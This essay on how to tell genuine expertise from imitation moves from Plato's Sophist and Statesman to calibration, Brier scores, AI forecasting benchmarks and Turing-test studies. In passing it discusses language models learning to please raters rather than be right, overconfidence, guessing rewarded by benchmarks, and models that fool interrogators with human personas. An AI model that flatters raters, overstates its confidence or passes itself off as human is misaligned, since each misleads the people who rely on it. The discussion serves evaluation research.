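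Some image-makers keep the true proportions of the original. Others change them, as sculptors of colossal statues do when they enlarge the upper parts, which would otherwise look too small from the ground. The result looks right only from where the viewer stands. A novice is in that position with an expert's subject, because he sees it from a distance.

Before the Visitor can call the sophist a maker of false appearances, he has to answer an argument from the philosopher Parmenides that seems to make falsehood impossible. According to the argument, to say something false is to say what is not, but what is not is nothing, and a person who says nothing has made no statement. The Visitor replies that a false statement is about something real but attributes to it something different from what is the case. For example, "Theaetetus is flying", said while Theaetetus is sitting, is a well-formed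 but false statement about him, and an imitator's advice can also be well formed and false.

He can then complete the definition:

```
Production
├─ by gods
└─ by human beings
   ├─ of real things
   └─ of images
      ├─ true to the original's proportions
      └─ adjusted to the viewer
         ├─ made with tools
         └─ made with one's own voice or body
            ├─ by someone who knows the thing imitated
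            └─ by someone who has only opinions about it
               ├─ and thinks he knows: the simple imitator
               └─ and suspects that he does not
                  ├─ long speeches to crowds: the demagogue
                  └─ short arguments in private: the SOPHIST
```

Someone who knows Theaetetus well and mimics the way he stands is imitating with knowledge. Many people who don't know what justice is try to seem just, in word and deed, by acting out their opinion of it. They are imitating on opinion alone. A retired surgeon who plays a surgeon in a film and an actor who has watched other films may give equally good performances, but only the surgeon should be trusted to treat a patient.

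The next division separates the sincere quack from the fraud. The simple imitator mistakes his opinions for knowledge, as the phrenologists did. The sophist has been in so many arguments that he strongly suspects, and somewhat fears, that he doesn't know what he pretends to know.

Socrates would be hard to place on this tree by his manner, because he too argues in private, asks short questions and makes people contradict themselves. He differs in saying that he doesn't know, so he isn't pretending to be wise, although some of his contemporaries thought his modesty was itself a pretence. To decide whether they were right, an observer would have to find out what Socrates knew and what he believed about his own knowledge, which the way he talked wouldn't settle. The tree includes a description of what the imitator lacks, but a novice can't use it to tell who lacks it, which was also the difficulty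 in the *Charmides*.

### Removing the statesman's rivals

In the *Statesman* the Visitor looks for a real expert, someone who knows how to govern. His partner is now a boy, also called Socrates. They classify ruling as a kind of knowledge and narrow it down to the care of herds. The boy then proposes to split herds into human beings and animals.

The Visitor says Young Socrates has gone too fast. His division is like dividing humanity into Greeks and barbarians because there is a single word for everyone who isn't Greek. Barbarians have no common language or customs and share only the fact that they aren't Greek. One might as well divide the numbers into 10,000 and all the rest. Dividing them into odd and even would be better, since each half has a character of its own. The Visitor explains that every real kind is a part of something, but not every part is a real kind. A crane that could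 name things might make the same mistake, sorting all animals into cranes and beasts and putting human beings among the beasts.

"Non-expert", like "barbarian", groups people only by what they are not. The fraud, the student who has memorised the exam and the chemist with strong views on vitamins have only their lack of expertise in common, so there is no reason to expect one test to catch them all. An assessor who asks only whether someone is "a real expert" repeats the boy's mistake of treating such a group as a single kind.

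The Visitor's own division goes on to define the ruler as a herdsman of tame, hornless, two-footed land animals. This definition doesn't single out the ruler, because merchants, farmers, millers, trainers and doctors can all claim to look after human beings too. A cowherd has no such rivals, since he feeds, doctors and breeds his cows himself.

To deal with these rivals, the Visitor turns to weaving. If weaving is the craft that looks after clothes, carders, spinners, menders and launderers can claim to be weavers, and so can spindle-makers. One has to remove these claimants one by one, by saying what each contributes. He calls this dividing by limbs, as one cuts up a sacrificial animal, because the crafts are parts of one working whole and don't divide neatly in two.

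He removes the ruler's rivals in the same way:

- People who make what a city needs, such as tools, vessels, vehicles and food, supply the ruler but don't rule.
- Slaves, traders, hired labourers and clerks serve the city, as do priests and diviners.
- The politicians who actually govern existing cities claim the title most loudly, and the Visitor calls them the greatest impostors and sophists of all. (His reasons involve the place of law under expert rule.)
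- Generals, judges and public speakers with a good purpose are the closest to the ruler, and he removes them last.

He compares the last stage to refining gold. Workers first wash away earth and stones, which is easy, but they need fire to separate the gold from the copper and silver that remain. A general knows how to fight a war, but being a good general doesn't tell him whether to fight it. A speaker knows how to persuade people, but not whether the situation calls for persuasion or force. The ruler's expertise is to decide such questions and to weave together what the others do.

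The resulting procedure is to list everyone who could claim the role, including those who have an honest claim to part of it, and then to find, for each of them, something he does that the expert doesn't, or something the expert does that he can't. The easy cases come first, but the people whose work is closest to the expert's will probably take most of the effort. For the doctor who decides which headaches need a scan, these would include the radiographer, who knows how to take one, and the nurse with a good checklist, who knows which listed symptoms call for one. Neither is an imitator, but either could look like the person who should decide.

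### Does the method find the difference or assume it?

Aristotle complained in the *Prior Analytics* that someone who uses division assumes what he ought to prove. To define a human being, for example, he divides animals into mortal and immortal and puts human beings with the mortal ones. The division shows only that human beings are one or the other, so he must already know that they are mortal.

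In the *Sophist*, the Visitor classes the sophist as an imitator on the grounds that nobody can know everything, an argument he made before he drew the final tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he chooses his divisions to suit his target, splitting expertise into producing and acquiring in the *Sophist*, and knowledge into practical and theoretical in the *Statesman*. An investigator with a mistaken idea of the target would divide in the wrong places and still reach a definition. Vlasits concludes that division needs norms, because without them it can produce true descriptions that miss what matters.

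In *Pigs in Plato*, Ambuel criticizes the method more sharply. He says that the *Sophist* offers an example of division but no criteria for dividing properly, and that it begins by assuming that the sophist has a craft, which Plato denies elsewhere. In the *Gorgias*, sophistry is one of the four flatteries. If Ambuel is right, the Visitor has assumed the point in dispute before he starts dividing. Vlasits's reading weakens the objection a little, since he takes the Visitor's "productive" kind to cover any capacity to make something, with or without craft. But the general danger remains, because an assessor who starts by asking what kind of medical expertise a chatbot has will probably conclude that it has some.

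Larsen (2020) defends the Visitor in *Differentiating philosopher from statesman according to work and worth*, arguing that collection (gathering similar things under one heading) and division were never meant to give a full account of what a sophist or a statesman is. They distinguish each from the others well enough for the inquiry to continue, and the result depends on what else has been compared. This seems the best answer to Aristotle. A patient can avoid quacks without a complete theory of medicine, but she needs to know how they differ from doctors. Whoever makes a division must at least state each difference, so someone else can ask for the evidence.

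Critics have also objected that the method ignores worth. The Visitor says that, for his purposes, a general is no more dignified an example of a hunter than a louse-catcher. Stanley Rosen, Francisco Gonzalez and Drew Hyland conclude that such a method can't tell philosophers from sophists, because the two differ largely in worth. Larsen replies that the Visitor first asks what work each does so that he can judge their worth by something better than reputation. Socrates follows the same order in the *Gorgias*, where he wants to settle what rhetoric is before anyone says whether it is admirable. Ambuel, by contrast, finds a rule in the *Phaedrus* and the *Philebus* that good divisions follow relative value, and thinks the Visitor's procedures are in tension with it.

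Larsen's order seems right for picking out an imitator. We can establish that the cook aims at pleasure and the doctor at health without ranking the two. But we have to know what health is to see that the cook's diet doesn't produce it, and division won't give us that knowledge.

The *Statesman* gives mixed evidence on whether Plato himself gives the method up. The Visitor at first recommends cutting through the middle, into halves as nearly equal as possible. Ambuel argues that this rule is incompatible with dividing by real kinds, though the Visitor presents the two as working together. The boundaries between real kinds, like the joints of a body, don't generally fall halfway along. When the Visitor later divides by limbs, he drops the halves without quite admitting it. But Ambuel also points out that the Visitor never rejects the definition of the human herd and only calls it incomplete.

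The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the herd division is a deliberate lesson. On this reading, the boy wrongly thought that ruling differs from other herding because of the animals' physical traits, so the Visitor followed that idea until it was plainly absurd. Kenneth Dorter, in a 1994 book on these dialogues, is among the scholars who have found many faults in the division. The encyclopedia also cites him for the view that Plato never wrote the *Philosopher*, a third dialogue that the speakers seem to promise, because doing the exercise for his readers would have spoiled it. If so, the two dialogues train readers to divide well and notice their mistakes rather than give them a recipe. Vlasits, too, thinks the *Statesman* improves division by adding norms, such as going slowly and dividing into as few parts as possible. The Visitor abandons the idea that one can always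 cut things in two, but he keeps comparing the expert with his rivals until the end.

### Plato's marks and AI systems

Socrates's complaint about rhetoric fits the training of language models on human ratings fairly closely. People who rate a model's medical answers without being able to judge the medicine are much like the jury of children, and the model could learn to please them as the cook does. The comparison fails where an automatic checker rewards only answers that work. Even a system trained entirely for approval might often be right, since people sometimes like the truth. Socrates's demand for an account raises a separate question, because a model can produce explanations as easily as advice.

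Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, object to the distinction between appearance and reality that much of this debate relies on, and describe ways of thinking about the system without it. An assessor can accept much of this objection. She can test a medical chatbot by comparing its answers to the original cases with its answers to altered ones, to see whether they stay right, without deciding whether it is really a doctor.

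*The virtuous technologist* (2026), an article in *Theory and Research in Education*, draws three marks of an expert from the *Gorgias*: consistently producing excellent work, being able to pass the skill on to the next generation, and using it ethically. Giving an account isn't among them. The article applies the marks to the engineers who build AI and to the people who should teach them, not to AI systems. Consistently excellent work is the most useful mark for an assessor. Successful teaching is open to Grundmann's objection that phrenologists managed it too. Ethical use matters a great deal in deciding whether to trust someone with dangerous skills, but it doesn't show whether they have them, since a poisoner may know as much medicine as any doctor.

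Plato's procedure of removing rivals may be more useful for testing AI systems than either of his marks. Suppose a chatbot does well in a written exam on headaches. Its designers would like to explain this by medical competence, but that explanation has rivals, and a test designer can look for a case that separates each of them from competence:

| Rival explanation of the good score | A case that separates it from competence |
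|---|---|
| It had already met the exam questions | New questions that nobody has published |
| It looks up a guideline and repeats it | A patient whom the guideline doesn't cover |
| It calls nearly every headache harmless | A set of cases in which half are dangerous |
| It reacts to textbook phrases | The same illness in a patient's own rambling words |
| It says what people like to hear | A patient who needs unwelcome advice |

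"It only imitates a doctor" isn't on the list because it groups together different kinds of imitation, just as "barbarian" groups together different peoples. Nobody can design a case on which the imitation would fail until someone says how it works.

The GPT-4 cipher experiment, which compared likely and unlikely messages, had this form. It also showed that two explanations can each be partly true, since the model still decoded some of the unlikely messages. A division can't express that an explanation is partly true. It also can't guarantee that the list of explanations is complete, and a system using a shortcut nobody thought of will pass every case in the table. If the chatbot misses two of forty dangerous headaches, the designer knows which rival explanations have become less plausible, but she still has to work out how often it would miss one in an ordinary clinic and whether a doctor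 would have missed fewer.

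## How is reliable judgement measured, in people and in AI systems?

An assessor can measure how often a doctor misses dangerous headaches by following her patients for a few months and counting the missed cases. Many judgements can't be checked this way. No later event shows whether an essay deserved its grade, and the outcome of a forecast about 2050 will come too late to help anyone choose a forecaster today. Psychologists have proposed several measures of good judgement, which differ mainly in what the assessor has to know.

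### Discrimination and consistency

An assessor can learn something about a judge without knowing any right answers. Weiss and Shanteau argued in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) that experts must respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones. They combined the two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio:

CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

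Suppose a doctor, a guesser and a quack read the records of three patients. Patient A has a tension headache, patient B has an infection that needs treatment this week, and patient C is bleeding inside the skull. Each reader rates the urgency of every case from 1 to 10, then rates the same records again a few weeks later.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | Between cases | Between repeats | Ratio |
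|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1, 2 | 6, 5 | 9, 10 | 32 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Guesser | 2, 8 | 9, 3 | 4, 10 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Quack | 10, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 1 | 32 | 0.5 | 64 |

The variation between cases is the variance of the three patients' average ratings (1.5, 5.5 and 9.5 for the doctor), multiplied by two because each patient has two ratings. The variation between repeats is the average variance within each patient's pair of ratings.

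The quack rates patients by age, and patient A happens to be the oldest. His ratio equals the doctor's, although he would treat the bleeding patient last. A high ratio is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, because anyone who consistently applies a wrong rule also gets one. The ratio does expose a quack who calls every headache harmless, since his ratings never differ between patients.

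Weiss and Shanteau report two studies in which the ratio distinguished experts from non-experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. But the ratio did not differ significantly between the three groups, and it was unrelated to flight experience. The ratio may miss what pilots learn, or flying hours may teach less about weather than expected.

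Inconsistency makes judgements less accurate. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's 11 scales, then compared the model with the clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The models contained no medical information beyond the clinicians' own habits, so their advantage must have come from applying those habits the same way every time.

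Repeating a question in the same words is a weak test of a language model's consistency, because developers can switch off the random element in its answers, and it will then usually repeat itself. A better test of a medical chatbot changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the symptoms or the patient's phrasing. The assessor can then compare how much the advice changes with how much it changes when she alters something that should matter, such as whether the patient takes a blood thinner. If the wording changed the advice as much as the blood thinner did, the ratio of the two effects would be near 1.

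An AI system's repeated forecasts on the same question can differ widely. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites work on a system in which a supervising model steps in when this happens. Letting the system search for information repeatedly, instead of once, reduced such cases from 21% to 6%. The question's wording stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how rewording a question would affect the forecasts, but it suggests that some inconsistency comes from what a system happens to read. Of the winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for bots, 86% combined several forecasts for each question. Averaging removes random error, much as Goldberg's models did, but leaves any mistake that all the attempts share.

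### Accuracy and calibration

When outcomes do become known, the usual measure is a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. A forecaster gives each event i a probability pᵢ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over N events,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. A doctor who gives an 80% probability of bleeding scores 0.04 if the patient is bleeding and 0.64 if not. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 without any skill.

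Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a doctor thinks a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right but states a probability of p, her expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 if she claims to be 100% sure. Stating high confidence can impress a patient, but it worsens the doctor's expected score unless she is right often enough to justify it.

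*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a method that Murphy published in 1973 to split the score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated doctor says patients have an 80% chance of bleeding, 80% of them turn out to be bleeding. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution is how far the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

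For example, 20 of 100 patients at a headache clinic have a dangerous condition, so the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Four advisers forecast as follows:

| Adviser | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80% for 20 patients, of whom 16 are in danger, and 5% for the other 80, of whom 4 are | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Overconfident doctor | the same two groups, but 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
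| Statistician | 20% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Quack | 0% for everyone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |

The statistician is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the clinic which patient to scan first. The overconfident doctor can, and the clinic could correct for her overconfidence by reading her "100%" as 80%. Good calibration alone therefore isn't evidence of medical expertise, and a medical expert may be poorly calibrated.

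The political psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' forecasts for nearly two decades. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether some quantity would rise, fall or stay much the same, and the experts gave each answer a probability. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, these experienced, highly educated experts did not beat untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting.

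Kahneman and Klein conclude that Tetlock's experts faced an impossible forecasting task, because history depends on too many accidents. They ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion seems plausible for forecasts over decades, but it doesn't apply to the next few months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some people are clearly better at forecasting than others, and Tetlock's experts may have been chosen for the wrong qualities.

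AI systems have had trouble with calibration. Metaculus tested a correction called Platt scaling on its bots' forecasts. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then multiplies by one constant and adds another, both fitted to past results. The correction lowered the bots' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so the gain came from better calibration rather than a better ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The gain was useful, given that the language model GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters by 0.02 on a different set of questions in 2025.

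These corrections need questions with known outcomes, which a medical chatbot may not have. Without correction, models may be overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and that training on human ratings makes this worse because raters often prefer confident answers. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that current forecasting agents, like people, are sometimes too confident.

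### When to say "I don't know"

An adviser who can't give a useful probability can decline to answer, but most tests of language models discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that false but plausible statements first arise as ordinary statistical errors, when a model can't distinguish them from facts during training. They persist, it argues, because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing.

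Guessing can raise a score but never lower it on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two chatbots can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 4 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers.

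A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and a system has probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − c(1 − p)

on average, against zero for declining. The system should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 1 point puts the break-even confidence at 50%, a penalty of 3 points at 75%, and a penalty of 9 points at 90%. With a 1-point penalty, the honest chatbot still scores 60, but the guesser falls to 28. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the established tests in this sort of way, since adding a few separate tests for false statements would leave the main incentive in place.

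The proposal seems right but incomplete, because a system also has to know how likely it is to be right. A chatbot might be 90% confident in a set of answers of which only 60% are correct. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, it will answer because its confidence is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose an average of 0.6 points each time. Training under such a penalty could teach it to decline more often, but it might learn to decline the wrong questions. For example, it might refer every headache to a doctor, which would avoid mistakes but wouldn't be very useful.

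Human experts seem to decline to answer more often than other people. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, 47 people compared pictures of bumblebees. Those with more years of experience gave more "don't know" answers (a correlation of 0.54), fewer wrong answers and, less clearly, fewer right ones. This result is tentative because the study had few experts. But an assessor who counted only right answers might have ranked the experienced observers below the beginners, so assessors should record both how often an adviser answers and how often those answers are right.

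### Reproducibly superior performance

The psychologist Anders Ericsson's test of expertise was reproducibly superior performance, which means that an expert consistently does better than others on tasks that represent the real work of the field. Chess is the standard example. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position and asked for a move. He found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best one. A player's rating is based on many games against other rated players, so one lucky win has little lasting effect on it.

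Whether an expert's judgement counts as reliable depends on what it is compared with. Researchers in Klein's tradition compare professionals with the best people in their field, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the same information, often a simple formula. The second standard is much harder to meet, and an experienced clinician may judge far better than a student but still do worse than a formula. A review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in 65.

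Without results of this kind, people tend to rely on reputation and experience, which are poor substitutes. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts rated each other consistently, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. An outsider could easily have taken this consistency as evidence that the rankings were right.

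Later work in other fields is mostly similar:

- In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their title, age, affiliation and previous work as advisers made no clear difference to their accuracy or calibration. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated.
- *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* asked people to predict whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Education, publications and experience had no detectable relationship with accuracy, but statistical skill did. More accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.
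- Cancer researchers made similar predictions in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*. Their Brier score was 0.61 in their own specialty and 0.52 outside it. The gap may be due to chance, but both scores are worse than they would have got by always saying 50%.

The participants in these studies were mostly trained people, so the results compare more experienced scientists with less experienced ones. They don't show that experience is useless or that an untrained person would do as well. Predicting whether a colleague's experiment will work again is also not a cancer researcher's main work. But a novice choosing between two qualified advisers has to make the same kind of comparison, and seniority seems to be little help. Peer judgement may work better among firefighters, whom Klein studied, because they watch each other work and see the results.

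### Are AI forecasters as good as the best people?

Researchers can apply Ericsson's standard to AI systems by having them forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI notes, the answers then can't have been in the training data. Tests on past events are much less trustworthy. The Metaculus review describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952, but had no such advantage on another set of questions. It also cites evidence that telling a model to disregard an outcome isn't enough, because models given that instruction still forecast far better than models that had no information about the outcome.

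The best-known running comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from databases of figures such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The test did not detect a difference, but a small one could still exist.

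The institute admits that its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the comparison is fair.

Its other objection concerns copying. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on a prediction market, which already reflects many people's estimates of the probability, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 entries with the prices they were shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

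Dominus also calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9 points on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% earns 50. The organisers' own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. So a model could appear to know a great deal about world events when nearly all its accuracy came from the price, as Max's came from his mathematician friend.

The superforecasters, who had also seen the market price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Both therefore seem to have added something beyond that price. Each also beats the price in a test that doesn't correct for 527 comparisons. Leaving out the correction is reasonable here because other people had singled out both beforehand. At least on these questions, the evidence for the AI system's skill is about as good as the evidence for the superforecasters' skill.

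Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions each season. In four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 9 to 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that this lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

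In September 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. The AI's developer says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months.

These results support the claim that the best AI forecasting systems are now roughly level with very good human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers. They don't yet show that the systems are better, and they show little about other kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and newer systems still need testing. Doctors face conditional questions in much of their work, because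 they have to predict what will happen if they prescribe one drug or another.

### Has the judge had a chance to learn?

Sometimes an assessor has no record to check and must decide whether to trust a judgement anyway. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein spent much of his studying how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition, but they ended up agreeing on two conditions:

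1. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen.
2. The person must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specific conditions. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has had the chance to learn the signs from many fires. A stock-picker also gets plenty of practice, but if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. When a skyscraper has unusual structural damage, there may be warning signs, but the commander has never had a chance to learn them.

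Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein tell of an early 20th-century physician who had a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. A good Brier score would have made him look like an expert, so an assessor has to ask whether the judge's own actions could have produced the results.

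A professional can meet these conditions for one task but not for another. An auditor may be good at assessing unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions.

They also explain why a judge's confidence can't replace these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People don't perceive where their intuitions come from, so a lucky guess can feel the same as recognition. Their confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, even when it is sparse and repetitive. A quack with a simple theory of headaches may therefore be more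 confident than a doctor who has noticed that two of the symptoms don't fit.

Confidence is more informative when someone has faced consequences for being wrong. Klein's examples are weather forecasters and engineers, who often refuse to judge matters outside their competence. But the assessor is then relying on the feedback these people have had, so she would need to know about it before giving their confidence any weight.

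It is less clear how the second condition, practice with feedback, applies to a language model that has never learned what happened to anyone it advised. Taken literally, the condition rules the model out. But its training text includes case reports that describe a patient's symptoms and then reveal the diagnosis. When the model learns to predict the next words of such a report, the recorded diagnosis corrects its guess. It could learn some real medical cues this way, much as a student does from a textbook.

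This second-hand feedback has gaps. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and a hospital note may record what the doctor believed without saying whether it was true. Some cues have never been written down. Researchers who interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit found that the nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, partly from signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. A few of those signs were the opposite of what indicates infection in adults. A model trained only on the earlier literature could not have learned them, and it might have confidently applied the adult signs to newborns.

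The forecasting evidence suggests that feedback on outcomes in a particular field helps but may not be essential. According to the Metaculus review, a small model trained on questions with known outcomes achieved a better Brier score (0.179) than a much larger model without that training (0.211). Yet none of the small models trained this way matched the best general-purpose models of the time. The general-purpose models may have learned enough from their training text, although outsiders don't know everything their developers trained them on.

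A system without outcome feedback could therefore be accurate, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions are most useful when no record shows whether it is. To apply them to a medical chatbot with no such record, an assessor would have to show that its training text contains the relevant cues and that the recorded outcomes are right. Even the chatbot's developers might find that difficult, and following up a few hundred patients would probably be easier.

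## What does passing an imitation game show?

In an imitation game, a judge questions a genuine member of some group and a pretender, and the pretender passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Questioning a candidate can take a few minutes, whereas following up a few hundred patients takes months. What a pass shows depends on who the judge is and whom the pretender imitates.

### Turing's game

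The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known imitation game in 1950, to replace the question of whether machines can think. He began with a man and a woman who answer an interrogator's written questions from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

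Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that this was a forecast, although a contest held for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death treated it as a pass mark. The winning chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its mistakes.

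In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, took turns as interrogator and human witness. The researchers told some models little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave others the added persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The baselines were ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and the language model GPT-4o without a persona. A later experiment lengthened the games to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which its developer had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

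The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

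The interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing. But they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human much more often than they picked the real person. *Cultural Competence in Context*, a 2026 study in Finland, reports a pass in Finnish too, in an experiment that 36 people completed.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result by following Turing's rules more closely. They set no time limit, and they also ran the game between a man and a woman to measure how often interrogators are wrong. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, and the language model GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37.

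The difference from the earlier passes is more likely due to the choice of model and instructions than to time limits or the stricter benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its instructions told it to answer in formal language. The newer GPT-4o did about as badly as ELIZA when it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since they found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and two models passed Jones and Bergen's 15-minute version. The stricter benchmark doesn't explain the difference either. Interrogators were wrong in 57% of the games between a man and a woman, and both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fooled people more often than that, though in a different setting.

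### Seeming human and being an expert

A quack would pass Turing's test simply by being human. The test also rewards a machine for concealing expertise. If an interrogator asks both witnesses how a blood thinner changes the treatment of a head injury, the one who gives a full, immediate answer is probably the machine. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators tended to be more accurate when they chose a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

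An imitation game tests how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. Real people don't always fit that idea. In an earlier version with one witness at a time, judges took the human participants for human only 66% of the time, according to *Who are you?* (2026). So an imitator can do better than a real person, and a quack who has studied what patients expect of a doctor might seem more like a doctor than a real one does.

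Changing the judge and the target changes what the game measures. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) let language models imitate one another. Model A passes against model B if a copy of B, acting as judge, can tell A from another copy of B with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin. They ran the game among nine models, and the ranking broadly agreed with ordinary benchmarks. The models also asked more questions about science and logic than human interrogators usually do.

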